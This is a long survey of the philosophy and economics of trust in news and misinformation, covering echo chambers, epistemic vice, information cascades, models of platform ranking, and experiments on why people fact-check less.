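Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that trusting people more because they share one's political allegiance is not always a vice. She starts from the premise that people choose a party partly because of their values, so a shared party is evidence of shared values. Anyone who thinks her own values are right should expect people who share them to be right more often about questions of value. Many political claims mix fact with value. Suppose two equally well-informed friends tell a voter that the mayor has abused her office. What counts as abuse depends partly on values, so the voter has a reason to give more weight to the friend whose standards resemble her own.

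The argument is much less convincing for plain matters of fact. Millar, in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, objects that people who share a layperson's politics may be more likely to wish her well, and so less likely to deceive her, but that this does not make them better at answering scientific questions. Sharing a patient's politics, for example, does not help someone know how a tablet dissolves.

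Parties also combine positions that have little to do with one another, so agreeing with a party about taxes is a poor reason to expect its supporters to be right about vaccines. Even on questions of value, someone who shares a voter's standards may not understand those standards any better than she does, so it is not obvious why she should defer to that person.

Supporters of opposing parties can all use Rini's argument, and when they disagree about a fact, some of them will hold a false belief. This does not refute her argument, because a reasonable belief can be false. But it means that false news can spread among people who are each behaving sensibly. Rini looks for remedies in institutions such as social media platforms as well as in individual habits.

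### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

In 2020, Nguyen distinguished two ways that people who listen mainly to their own side can lose touch with other views. In an epistemic bubble, they do not hear other voices. This can happen unintentionally, for example when someone gets her news from friends who all vote the same way. In an echo chamber, they hear outsiders but have learned in advance to distrust them. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen describes an echo chamber as a social structure in which anyone who disagrees is automatically dismissed as untrustworthy.

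Suppose a woman in a bubble believes a false story about a vaccine. She does not distrust the national newspaper that disproved it, but she has never seen the article. If a colleague sends it to her, she will have a good reason to change her mind and will probably do so.

A man in an echo chamber believes the same story, but the broadcaster he trusts has told him that the newspaper lies to protect drug companies. When he reads the article, he reasons that the newspaper would have denied the story whether or not it was true. For him the denial is no evidence about the vaccine, just as a blind follower's agreement is no evidence for what the guru says. If the broadcaster also predicted the denial, the article confirms the prediction, and he may trust the broadcaster more.

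This is why new facts alone can burst a bubble but not an echo chamber. The man would first need some reason to trust the newspaper. He might get one if the newspaper kept being right about local events that he could check for himself and that the broadcaster got wrong. That would be Goldman's evidence from past success, but gathering it takes time, and the man would have to keep reading a newspaper he distrusts. Actual groups may also fall between the two types, with members who distrust some outsiders and have never come across others.

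### Whether the believer is at fault

The man in the echo chamber could be a victim or could be at fault. The philosopher Quassim Cassam takes the second view of an imagined conspiracy theorist called Oliver, who believes that government agents destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001 by controlled demolition. Reputable studies have refuted this, and Cassam says Oliver should have known better. He attributes the belief to Oliver's gullible, cynical and prejudiced character. Cassam calls these epistemic vices, meaning traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that systematically get in the way of knowledge.

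Levy argues that false beliefs typically come from reasonable trust in unreliable sources. He compares the believer to a detective in a crime story who reasons well from planted evidence and arrests an innocent person. Laypeople cannot assess climate science for themselves, so they look for signs that a speaker is competent and means them well. American conservatives see universities as left-wing, do not expect academics to be on their side, and turn to apparent experts who share their values. Levy thinks it is typically rational for them to reject the science if those apparent experts tell them that climate change is a hoax.

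Levy also thinks surveys exaggerate how many people hold strange beliefs. Shortly after Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of his crowd and Barack Obama's visibly larger one. Some Trump voters picked Trump's crowd as the larger. Levy finds it implausible that they believed this and concludes that most were expressing support for Trump.

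Levy supports his account with the finding that Republicans who know more about science are more likely to reject climate science. He takes this to show that they have a better sense of whom to defer to. But the same pattern would appear if knowledge made people better at defending what they already wanted to believe, so the finding does not favor Levy's account over Cassam's.

Millar objects to the idea that it is reasonable to trust political or religious leaders over scientists. Scientists are sometimes biased or dishonest, but he thinks there is vastly more evidence of bias and dishonesty among political and religious leaders, and people encounter the successes of science almost constantly. Someone who still prefers a politician's view of the climate is giving goodwill far more weight than competence. This objection is strong where laypeople can easily tell who the scientists are, but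 weaker where, as Levy says, others have imitated the signs by which laypeople recognize them.

Nguyen accepts that vices exist but thinks philosophers turn to them too quickly. He uses the term "hostile epistemology" for the study of how people's surroundings exploit weaknesses in their thinking, especially unavoidable ones. Because no one has time to investigate everything, people need rough signs that a question is settled. One such sign is the feeling that everything suddenly makes sense. Conspiracy theorists do not have to fit their theories to the truth, so they can design them to produce that feeling. The exploitation need not be deliberate. A food company that keeps adjusting its recipes towards whatever sells best may end up selling junk food without meaning to harm anyone.

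Oliver could be a victim of this kind. A fake institution may have copied the signs of expertise and then told him that all other sources lie. He would be relying on an institution to tell him which experts to trust, as Nguyen says everybody does, himself included. In Nguyen's view, people are responsible for responding to signs that they have gone wrong, but an echo chamber can hide those signs or explain them away.

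The dispute over Oliver depends largely on whether he ignored a sign of error that he could have used. Cassam's story does not settle this, because it leaves out how Oliver came to trust his sources. Levy expects people to change their minds quickly once they trust better sources, whereas a gullible or prejudiced person would presumably bring the same habits to the new sources. Bad sources and personal vices can also both mislead the same person. *How Vice Can Motivate Distrust in Elites and Trust in Fake News* argues that believers' vices worsen political division, which increases distrust of news from the other side.

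### Imitating a trustworthy source

*Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) describes how someone might deceive a person who has no marked vices. Porter starts from a model of trust by Mayer and colleagues (1995), in which people look for ability, benevolence (wishing them well) and integrity (principles they find acceptable). He argues that a manipulator can imitate all three.

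A manipulator can appear competent by inviting the audience to check a claim. In 2015 the American broadcaster Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs that turn people gay on its own troops, and he told new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Those who did would find reports from the BBC and the *Guardian* that the US military had considered developing such a weapon. The reports do not support the claim that it used one, but listeners would have seen respectable outlets confirm something that sounded absurd. Porter gives a similar example from the Flat Earth Society, whose forum takes readers through a calculation meant to show that nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the earth were round, then shows them such a photograph. Readers can check the arithmetic and still be wrong, because the error is in the assumption behind it.

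Some speakers inflate their credentials. Porter's example is Robert Malone, a doctor who worked on mRNA technology early in his career and has since claimed to have invented it, while other experts credit the vaccines to many collaborators. Other speakers tell their audience that credentials do not matter and that everyone should think for themselves.

Benevolence and integrity are easier to fake than expertise because faking them requires no technical knowledge. Manipulators flatter their listeners by calling them the few who can see the truth, promise to protect them, take up their political causes and tell emotional stories about their own sacrifices.

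Porter thinks that checking individual facts does little good once someone is under the illusion. If a woman trusts Jones's programme, a BBC report that contradicts it gives her a reason to distrust the BBC. Porter suggests undermining her trust in Jones instead, perhaps by showing that Jones does not have his listeners' interests at heart, though he admits that this would be difficult. Echo chambers use the same method to discredit outsiders, so its merit depends on the evidence for the accusation.

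Porter's cases show that such imitation is possible and what it looks like, but not how many people believe false things because of it. Porter accepts that vice and honest mistakes explain other cases.

### Doing one's own research

If others can steer a search as easily as Jones did, perhaps laypeople should not search at all. Levy writes that rational people defer rather than arrogantly "do their own research." Millar argues in more detail that where there is a clear expert consensus on a scientific question, laypeople, unlike experts, have an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to material whose main claims contradict it.

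Millar argues that people reject false claims mainly by comparing them with what they already know. An expert can spot the errors in an article that denies climate change, but a layperson knows too little to do so and tends to accept claims she cannot assess, especially if she sees them repeatedly. He cites an experiment in which people who had read a statement three times within two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the source was unreliable.

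Falsehoods can do harm even when people do not believe them. In another experiment, people estimated the scientific consensus more accurately after reading that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The improvement disappeared when they went on to read the false claim that there was no consensus. Corrections usually undo only part of such damage, and their effect often fades. Millar concludes that laypeople have little to gain and a good deal to lose from reading a dissenting article, since they can learn most of the truths in it elsewhere.

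The rule applies only where laypeople can identify the consensus, which Millar thinks is often easy. It does not prescribe what they should believe, and they remain free to study the evidence for the consensus.

Millar's rule protects only people who have already picked the right experts, which is one reason to look into dissenting views anyway. The man in the echo chamber could avoid mainstream science and think he was following the rule, because he believes the real experts are on his side. Lackey's churchgoer, who accepts whatever his pastor says about women, likewise cannot discover his mistake if he avoids everyone who disagrees. Nguyen suggests that trying out unfamiliar ideas for fun gives people some protection against this kind of trap.

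Anderson's test of responsibility also depends on some exposure to dissent. Readers can notice that the denier never answers the palaeontologist only if they read both. Millar would have them skip the exchange and find out what most scientists think, which is quicker and probably safer when the consensus is clear. But this rule does not apply to the many questions that matter to laypeople and have no clear consensus.

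Anderson points out that laypeople often have local or practical knowledge relevant to a scientific question, and that they are entitled to criticise the value judgements in applied science. The patient with the recalled tablets, for example, knows her own blood pressure readings and how much risk she is willing to accept.

Levy accepts a modest kind of inquiry. Porter explains that Levy uses the term "shallow research" for consulting sources that address non-experts and that people have good reason to think reliable, such as mainstream news, popular books and public lectures. A patient who reads the FDA's notice and compares lot numbers is doing something close to this, and Millar's argument gives her no reason to stop. The disagreement is about laypeople who try on their own to judge a dissenting case against a settled body of research. Millar's argument is most persuasive there, but it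 rests mainly on experiments about how people respond to false statements. Whether people who look for information end up better or worse informed is a separate empirical question.

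## Models of when checking pays and how copied errors spread

Whether a layperson should check a claim herself depends partly on whether checking would save more time than it takes. Economists have built simple models of this choice and of what happens when many people make it one after another. These models assume that people reason without error. Real people do not, but the assumption is useful because any false beliefs in the models must then come from people's circumstances and not from vices like those Cassam sees in Oliver.

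### The price of a check

A commuter reads in a local online group that the bridge on her way to work is closed. If she believes the post and it is false, she wastes 60 minutes on a detour. She can phone the highways department first, which takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of false reports. We assume the check never rejects a true report.

Let q be the probability that the post is false. If she believes it without checking, she loses 60q minutes on average. If she checks, she spends 10 minutes for certain and still loses the hour in the tenth of cases where the check misses a falsehood, so her average loss is 10 + 6q. Checking is better when

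60q > 10 + 6q, which means q > 10/54, or about 0.19.

If nine in ten posts in the group are true, she loses less time by believing them all than by checking them. Each false post she believes takes an hour from her, which averages 6 minutes per post, compared with 10.6 if she checks every one. In general, a check that takes c minutes and catches a share d of falsehoods saves time on average when the claim is false with probability above c/(dL), where L is the number of minutes lost by acting on a falsehood.

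A very doubtful post is not worth checking either, because she can ignore it. Suppose that believing a true post saves her a 30-minute drive to the barrier and back. Checking then beats ignoring only if 30(1 − q) − 6q > 10, which holds when q is below about 0.56.

She also has a cheaper option, which is to look at who wrote the post. Suppose this source check takes one minute and catches half of the falsehoods. Her average loss is then 1 + 30q. If she makes at most one check, her best choice depends on q as follows:

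| Probability that the post is false | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Believe it without a check |
| 0.03 to 0.38 | Check the source |
| 0.38 to 0.56 | Verify the claim |
| Above 0.56 | Ignore it |

With other numbers the boundaries move and some rows may disappear, but a quick source check can easily be a better use of time than verification, even if it misses half of all falsehoods. This fits the Singaporeans who said they judged the source and the message first and looked further only if they were unsure. It also fits the Europeans who did not check doubtful information because they already knew it was unreliable.

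The threshold rises as the stakes fall. If a mistake would lose you less than about 11 minutes, a 10-minute check isn't worth doing, however doubtful the claim. Most mistakes about politics are this minor for the person who makes them. A voter who is wrong about the crime rate can be hurt by the mistake only through her vote, which almost never decides anything. Suppose she would lose 1,000 hours under the wrong government, and her vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding the election. A false belief that changes her vote then loses her about a third of a second on average.

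The economist Anthony Downs made this argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and the result is known as rational ignorance. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) reprints, Downs describes the individual's vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". Voters benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not they are well informed themselves, and none can produce those benefits alone, so each leaves the work of becoming informed to others. Downs concluded that elections do not reflect the true consent of the governed.

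Downs thought that, instead of guessing, a voter could rationally rely on someone with similar goals and more information, as long as that person's judgement was not so much worse than the voter's that it cancelled the advantage. This is close to Rini's case for trusting people who share one's values, but Downs also required the trusted person to know more.

The argument for rational ignorance depends on counting only the believer's own losses. Suppose 10 million citizens would each lose 1,000 hours under the wrong government, and one voter's false belief has a 1 in 10 million chance of putting it in power. On average, that belief makes the citizens lose 1,000 hours in total. A voter who cared about all of them would spend 10 minutes on a check. Some people also check political claims because they are curious or do not want to look foolish in an argument.

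The cost model predicts that people check more when the stakes rise, when checking gets easier and when claims look more doubtful. The experiment in which a fivefold bonus did not significantly increase fact-checking counts somewhat against it. If a simple reminder made people check more, that would also count against the model, because a reminder changes none of these factors.

### Learning whom to trust

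The commuter's estimate of q depends on how far she trusts the source. People who cannot check a report often judge its source by how plausible the report seems. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a news market in which this happens. A small example shows the core of the reasoning.

A new website reports that the mayor took a bribe. Its readers know that the site is either always right or no better than a coin toss, and they think the two equally likely. A critic of the mayor gave the accusation a probability of 0.8 before reading the report, and a supporter gave it 0.2.

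Bayes' rule, which says how new evidence should change a probability, tells each of them how far to trust the site. If h is the probability that the reader gave to the bribe beforehand, then

Pr(site is reliable | it reports the bribe) = 0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5 × 0.5) = h / (h + 0.5).

The term 0.5h is the chance that the site is reliable and the mayor guilty. The term 0.5 × 0.5 is the chance that the site is guessing and guesses "guilty". The result is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, for the critic and 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, for the supporter. They began with the same opinion of the site, read the same report and made no mistakes, but the critic now trusts the site about twice as much.

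The report does bring their views of the mayor a little closer. The critic's probability of guilt rises from 0.8 to 0.92 and the supporter's from 0.2 to 0.43. Now suppose that a rival site, about which they know equally little, reports that the mayor is innocent. Both readers return to their original views of the mayor. But the critic now gives the site that reported the bribe a 0.53 probability of being reliable and the rival 0.13. The supporter's figures are reversed.

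These differences grow when a site reports on many subjects. Suppose it takes the critic's side on five unrelated questions, and on each one the critic initially gives that side an 80% chance of being right, while the supporter gives it 20%. After reading all five reports, the critic is 91% sure that the site is reliable, and the supporter thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is.

An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to report what its readers already believe. If all its readers are critics of the mayor who take its reports at face value, they will put the probability that it is reliable at 0.62 if it reports the bribe and 0.29 if it reports his innocence, whatever its journalists have found. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of bias can emerge even though it can leave everyone in the market worse off.

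Evidence that does not come from the outlet prevents this. Suppose a court convicts the mayor on evidence that both readers accept. Both should then put the probability that the site is reliable at 2/3, because a reliable site was certain to report the bribe and a guessing site had an even chance of doing so. If the court instead establishes that he is innocent, both know that the site was guessing. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict that bias will be less severe where consumers receive independent evidence of the truth. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and they present evidence consistent with both predictions.

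This model's result depends mostly on the lack of independent evidence. It also depends on the assumption that even the worst site is no worse than random. Under that assumption, a report of guilt still makes the supporter think guilt more likely. If he thought the site was more likely to lie than to tell the truth, the same report would make him more confident of the mayor's innocence, as happens in Nguyen's echo chambers.

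Readers would trust outlets that agree with them whether they were prejudiced or behaving as the model assumes, so the fact that partisans trust different outlets is not evidence for or against the model. A better test would let both sides see who turned out to be right. If their trust stayed as far apart as before, they would not be updating as the model assumes.

### Why the third person copies

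People can also look at what others have concluded. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model people who decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour. Each person sees what earlier people chose, but not their reasons.

The same reasoning applies to accepting a claim. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint about it, such as a half-remembered article or a relative's experience. Each hint points to the right answer two times in three, independently of the others. People whose evidence is evenly balanced decide by tossing a coin.

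The first person follows her hint. If she accepts the claim, everyone knows that her hint favoured it. The second person also accepts if his hint agrees with hers. If his hint points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people have accepted the claim, and the third person's own hint is against it. She can use the odds to decide what to do. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and they start at 1.

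- The first acceptance doubles the odds, because a favourable hint is twice as likely if the claim is true (2/3) as if it is false (1/3).
- The second acceptance is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss. Its probability is 5/6 if the claim is true (2/3 plus half of 1/3) and 2/3 if it is false (1/3 plus half of 2/3). It multiplies the odds by 5/4.
- Her own hint halves the odds.

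The result is 2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4. The claim is still more likely to be true than false, so she accepts it against her own hint. She would also have accepted it with a favourable hint, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and copies too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

The cascade can easily be wrong. Suppose the claim is false. The first two people both accept it if she has a misleading hint, which has probability 1/3, and he then accepts as well, which has probability 2/3. That makes 2/9. They both reject it with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third person is in the position of the first. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and everyone follows. The share of cascades that end wrong is therefore

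(2/9) / (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A person who followed only her own hint would be wrong 33% of the time. Seeing what thousands of others chose hardly improves on this, because the choices in a cascade reflect only the first few hints. If 101 people wrote down their hints before anyone spoke and then went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 3,700 attempts.

For the same reason, agreement adds little evidence when it is not independent. Once a cascade has begun, each further person accepts the claim whether it is true or false, so each acceptance leaves the odds that it is true unchanged. Goldman made the same point about a guru's blind followers. Partial copying is nearly as bad. If each follower copies nine times in ten and otherwise goes by an independent hint, about 20 followers supply as much evidence as one independent person. The hundreds of thousands of Facebook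 users who shared the old inhaler recall in 2018 probably added very little evidence to the original article.

A better-informed leader can even make things worse. Suppose the first person's hint is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two-thirds of the time. If the second person's hint conflicts with her choice, he copies her instead of tossing a coin, because her choice outweighs his hint. Everyone after him copies her too, so they are all wrong 30% of the time, slightly more often than if her hint had been no better than theirs.

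Cascades are easy to break because the people in them know how little evidence they rest on. After two acceptances, the odds that the claim is true are 5/2. Suppose a public notice then appears against the claim, and such notices are right only 60% of the time, less often than any one person's hint. The notice lowers the odds to 5/3. The next person with a contrary hint lowers them to 5/6 and rejects the claim. People are then using their own information again, even if a million others had copied before the notice.

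Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of such notices when each hint and each notice is right 75% of the time. Without notices, 81% of cascades end up right. With an average of ten notices per thousand decisions, 98% do. They also describe a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This is consistent with a fragile cascade, although villagers who tasted the corn were also learning from their own experience.

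The key assumption is that people see others' choices but not the reasons behind them. If they could see everyone's hints, enough contrary hints would eventually correct a mistake. The choice must also be limited to a few options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in what they do then reveal what they know. A share button gives people only two options, sharing a post or not, so their choices reveal much less.

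If later people's choices still vary with their private information, they are not in a cascade. Laboratory experiments can test this because the researchers give participants their private information. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at how a belief responds to new evidence as it becomes more popular. New evidence can break a cascade as easily after a million followers as after two. If a belief gets harder to dislodge as more people hold it, something else is probably sustaining it, such as fear of disapproval.

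### What a platform gains from like-minded users

On social media, a ranking system largely determines whose choices people see and who will see theirs. In *Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2021) model users who receive an article and can share it, ignore it or make the effort to inspect it, which shows for certain whether it contains misinformation. Users want others to reshare their posts but fear being caught spreading falsehoods. Once an article has gone viral, users who disagree with it inspect it, while those who agree share it unchecked.

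Sometimes nobody inspects at all. This can happen if even the most sceptical user finds that

(probability that the article is false) × (penalty for sharing a falsehood − value of the expected reshares) ≤ cost of inspecting.

The penalty here includes the credit a user gives up by not exposing the falsehood. The condition resembles the commuter's calculation, except that reshares give people a reason not to check. Suppose the most sceptical user thinks the article has an even chance of being false, the penalty is 30 and inspection costs 10. Without reshares she would inspect, because half of 30 is more than 10. If she expects reshares worth 15, the net penalty falls to 15, and she does not inspect because half of 15 is less than 10.

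Whether users check an article before sharing it depends largely on who will see it next. Homophily is the tendency of like-minded people to be connected to each other. When it is low, users who agree with an extreme article are more careful because they expect opponents to see and inspect it. A small increase in homophily can even reduce misinformation, because opponents become more willing to inspect an article that they would be passing on to other opponents. Strong homophily increases misinformation, because people who agree with the article are rarely connected to anyone who would expose it.

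Acemoglu and colleagues then let a platform choose who sees what, and assume that it seeks engagement regardless of whether the content is true. If all the available articles are fairly moderate, the platform gets the most engagement by verifying them itself, labeling them as verified and showing them widely. If extreme articles are available, it does better to leave them unverified and show them to the most extreme users who agree with them.

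*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) replaces inspection with a "dislike", a public statement that an article is misleading. The payoffs in its worked example show why separating users can be worthwhile. Half the users lean left and half lean right. A right-wing article is true with probability 1/3. True articles always support the correct side, and misleading ones support either side at random. By the same reasoning as for the mayor's critic and supporter, right-leaning users think the article is true with probability 3/7, and left-leaning users with probability 1/5.

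Sharing a true article earns 1 point and sharing a false one loses 1 point. Reshares add at most half a point, if every user reshares, and dislikes subtract points on the same scale. For a right-leaning user, sharing the article is therefore worth 3/7 − 4/7, or about −0.14 points, before counting reshares and dislikes.

- **The platform shows the article to everyone.** Left-leaning users dislike it, which costs a sharer 0.25. Even if all the right-leaning users reshared it, they would add only 0.25. Sharing is still worth −0.14, so nobody shares.
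- **The platform shows it only to right-leaning users.** Reshares add 0.25 and there are no dislikes. Sharing is worth 0.11, so half of all users share the article.

If an article is true nine times in ten, the platform would instead show it to left-leaning users too, since they would also share it and hiding it from them would halve engagement. With these payoffs, separating users increases engagement when the article's probability of being true is between about 0.29 and 0.40. Below that range nobody would share it, and above it everyone would. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform separates users when an article's reliability is below a threshold and connects them all when it is above it. The threshold rises when users are more polarised or the subject is more divisive.

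Checks by other people can backfire in this model. If a regulator removes 30% of misleading articles, users reasonably trust the remaining articles more, and in the worked example left-leaning users become willing to share them. The platform then shows them to everyone, so a misleading article reaches 70% of users on average, counting the removed ones, up from 50% with no removals. Removing more than half of the misleading articles does reduce their reach.

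Something similar can happen when the platform has to reveal where an article came from. Suppose this gives each user a 3 in 16 chance of spotting misinformation. The platform can show the article to two users before everyone else. The rest know that two people have seen it, and they share it unless they spot a problem themselves. On average, about 54% of users then share a misleading article, more than in the like-minded cluster. The later users resemble the patient who believed her friend's post because she assumed an official had confirmed the recall.

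The results depend on two assumptions, that users fear being called out and that the platform earns nothing from their quarrels. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that clicks and viewing time are also engagement but treat sharing as the best proxy for it. If angry replies bring in as much revenue as reshares, a platform might gain more by showing people articles they hate. The outcome also changes if users do not care how others react, as in an earlier model by Papanastasiou, where people have more reason to check when they expect that others have not.

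*Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) objects that users in the 2024 version of the model cannot choose to inspect, and that their attention does not change with what they see on the platform. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, models of this type treat the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they cannot be used to identify which part of a real recommender system to change.

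In the model, the less reliable an article is, the less people share it, other things being equal. This seems to conflict with Vosoughi and colleagues' finding that misinformation spreads farther and faster than true news on social media. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that unreliable articles are often more sensational, and cite research in which the difference disappears after allowing for this. Field experiments on feeds could test the model more directly by showing unreliable articles to politically mixed audiences. If people shared them as readily there as among their own side, fear of being called out would not be what makes them careful.

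## Experiments on why people check less

In *Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking*, Jun, Meng and Johar (2017) found that readers checked less when they felt that other people were present, except when they knew that others would see what they did. By contrast, users in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues check an article before sharing it because they fear that others will catch their mistakes. If that fear is common, the presence of other people should make readers more careful.

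### Reading in company

The researchers ran eight online experiments with over 2,200 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each experiment had 175 to 385 participants (Mozes, 2017, *You're less apt to fact-check 'fake news' when it's on social media*).

In the first experiment, 175 people logged on to a simulated news site and read 36 headlines, such as "Scientists have officially declared the Great Barrier Reef to be dead", knowing that some were false. They could answer "true" or "false" to each headline, or flag it for fact-checking. Correct answers earned points worth small sums of money. About half the participants saw only their own username, while the rest also saw the names of 102 other people who were supposedly online. Those who saw the names flagged fewer headlines. Across the experiments, people on the simulated news sites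 flagged about 35% fewer headlines in company than alone, according to Columbia Business School's *Fake news finds fertile ground online*.

In another experiment, 371 people read the headlines either on the news site or as Facebook posts. On the news site, people flagged fewer headlines when names appeared. People who read the Facebook version flagged fewer whether or not names appeared, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News*. The researchers think that Facebook alone makes people feel that others are present, though Facebook posts also differ from news pages in other ways.

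Jun and her colleagues considered whether readers checked less because they left the work to others, followed a norm of taking people at their word, or felt safe in a crowd, as animals do in a herd. If readers were leaving the work to others, they should have checked as usual when the others could not help. But flagging also fell when each person worked and earned money independently, and when the other people online were supposedly reading something else. It even fell when the researchers said that the names shown might belong to people who had done the task weeks earlier, according to Information Today Europe's *Fact checking and group think*. The norm also explains the results poorly, because the presence of others reduced flagging without making people more likely to believe the headlines.

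The researchers therefore favoured the explanation that people feel safer in company, and they tested it by trying to make participants more vigilant. They asked some participants to think first about their past and present duties and obligations. Among participants in company, those who did this exercise flagged nearly twice as many headlines as those who did not, Columbia Business School reported. This fits the idea that crowds lower people's guard, but the exercise might also work on people who had merely forgotten to think about accuracy.

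If the researchers are right, many of these readers were like the patient who scrolled past the recall post, and were not offloading in the strict sense.

Flagging rose from 11% to 18% when participants learned that the group would see what they flagged. They then checked as often as people who thought they were alone. So an audience can make people careful, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume, but apparently only if people expect it to judge them.

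Participants who were with other people also greatly underestimated how much this would influence them. Researchers who survey people about why they do not check will probably miss this influence.

Flagging a headline is a weak form of checking, because participants did not open a source or look anything up, but left the headline for someone else to check later. The experiments therefore measure how ready people are to doubt a claim, and it is less clear how much the presence of others affects the effort they put into checking once they doubt it. The same team ran all eight experiments.

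*Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) used an online game to test how likes and shares affect fact-checking. About 8,600 players saw news articles, half of them from unreliable sites, and could share, like, fact-check or skip each one. The game displayed a random number of likes and shares beside each article. The higher the number, the less often players fact-checked articles from unreliable sites and the more often they liked or shared them. Because the numbers were random, they must have caused the difference.

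The correlation between the number of likes and the rate of fact-checking was −0.97. It compares averages for a few large groups of articles, so it shows that the trend was steady but not that it was large for any one player. The game also told players that "fact check" meant they did not trust an article. Some may therefore have checked popular articles less because they believed them more, which would differ from what Jun and her colleagues found. Players who took the likes for independent opinions would have had a reason to believe those articles, as in an information cascade.

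### Paying people to check

If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, paying them for accuracy should make them check more. *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* describes an experiment from October 2023 in which 662 Americans each judged whether 18 news items were true. Half of them could press a button to reveal the correct answer, up to nine times. Some participants earned a flat $3, and others earned 20 cents more for every correct judgement. A later test raised the bonus to a dollar.

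The bonus did not significantly change how often people checked. Those with the button used it on 40.1% of items if they earned the flat fee and on 38.8% if they could earn a bonus. Checking improved accuracy. Participants who had the button judged about 72% of items correctly, while those without it judged about 54% correctly, which is hardly better than chance.

A person who guesses right 54% of the time gains an average of 9 cents from a click under the 20-cent bonus and 46 cents under the one-dollar bonus. The simple cost model therefore predicts that everyone would use all nine clicks. But participants on flat pay already used about seven, so a bonus could have added only about two. The limit may also have led people to save clicks for harder items that never came. A bonus might have a larger effect where a check takes ten minutes and few people bother, but the experiment did not test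 that.

What people thought about an item affected checking more than the bonus did. They checked less when they had heard of the item before or thought it was easy to judge, and more when they considered the subject important to society. People who had heard of an item or found it easy were hardly better at judging it, so they apparently skipped checks because they felt they already knew the answer.

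### Understanding that belongs to someone else

People may feel that they understand something partly because others understand it. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told participants about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a light source. Some read that scientists fully understood how the rock glowed, and others read that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group read an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher.

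The effect disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People therefore seem to count knowledge as partly theirs if they could get access to it, rather than simply feeling cleverer when experts are clever. Sloman and Rabb also ran experiments to rule out some other explanations, such as that participants took the scientists' success as a sign that the phenomenon was easy to understand.

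Hardwig's layperson knows that the chemist has the evidence and she does not. Sloman and Rabb's participants seem to have partly overlooked this difference. A patient who feels that she understands why tablets fail a dissolution test, because the FDA understands it, has less reason to read further. Sloman and Rabb did not measure whether people with this borrowed sense of understanding check less, so this is only a plausible inference.

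Search engines make nearly all public knowledge feel available. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to find explanations online for questions such as how a zip works, and asked others to answer without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without outside help. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher.

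Searchers could not have learned about tornadoes by reading about zips. Giving people the text that searchers would have found, without a search, did not raise their ratings as much. Searching raised ratings even when the search engine returned nothing useful. Searchers might have been rating what they could explain with the internet at hand. To test this, the researchers showed participants pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own while they answered. Searchers chose the more active brains.

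*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) tested how well people remember information when they expect a computer to keep it for them. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, some believing that it would save the statements and others that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. In a further experiment, people remembered the names of the folders that held the statements better than the statements themselves.

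Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated another of the paper's experiments with a much larger sample and did not reproduce the result. In the original, Sparrow and her colleagues asked 46 students hard or easy trivia questions and then had them name the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, the students were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers. The replication was part of a project that repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers published in *Nature* and *Science*.

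That failure has little bearing on the typing experiments, which test a different claim. Schooler and Storm (2021) examined that claim in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*. They found that people offload memory onto a computer they trust, but not onto one that has lost their files before.

### Belief as the starting point

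People would also check less if belief came automatically and doubt took effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza. In Gilbert's view, a person cannot understand a statement without believing it at first, and can reject it only in a later step, which someone who is tired, hurried or distracted may never reach. The more familiar view, which he attributed to Descartes, is that people understand a statement first and then decide whether to accept it.

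The two views make different predictions about interruptions. If people accept or reject a statement after understanding it, an interruption should disrupt accepting and rejecting equally. If they believe it first, an interruption should leave them believing false statements but not make them doubt true ones.

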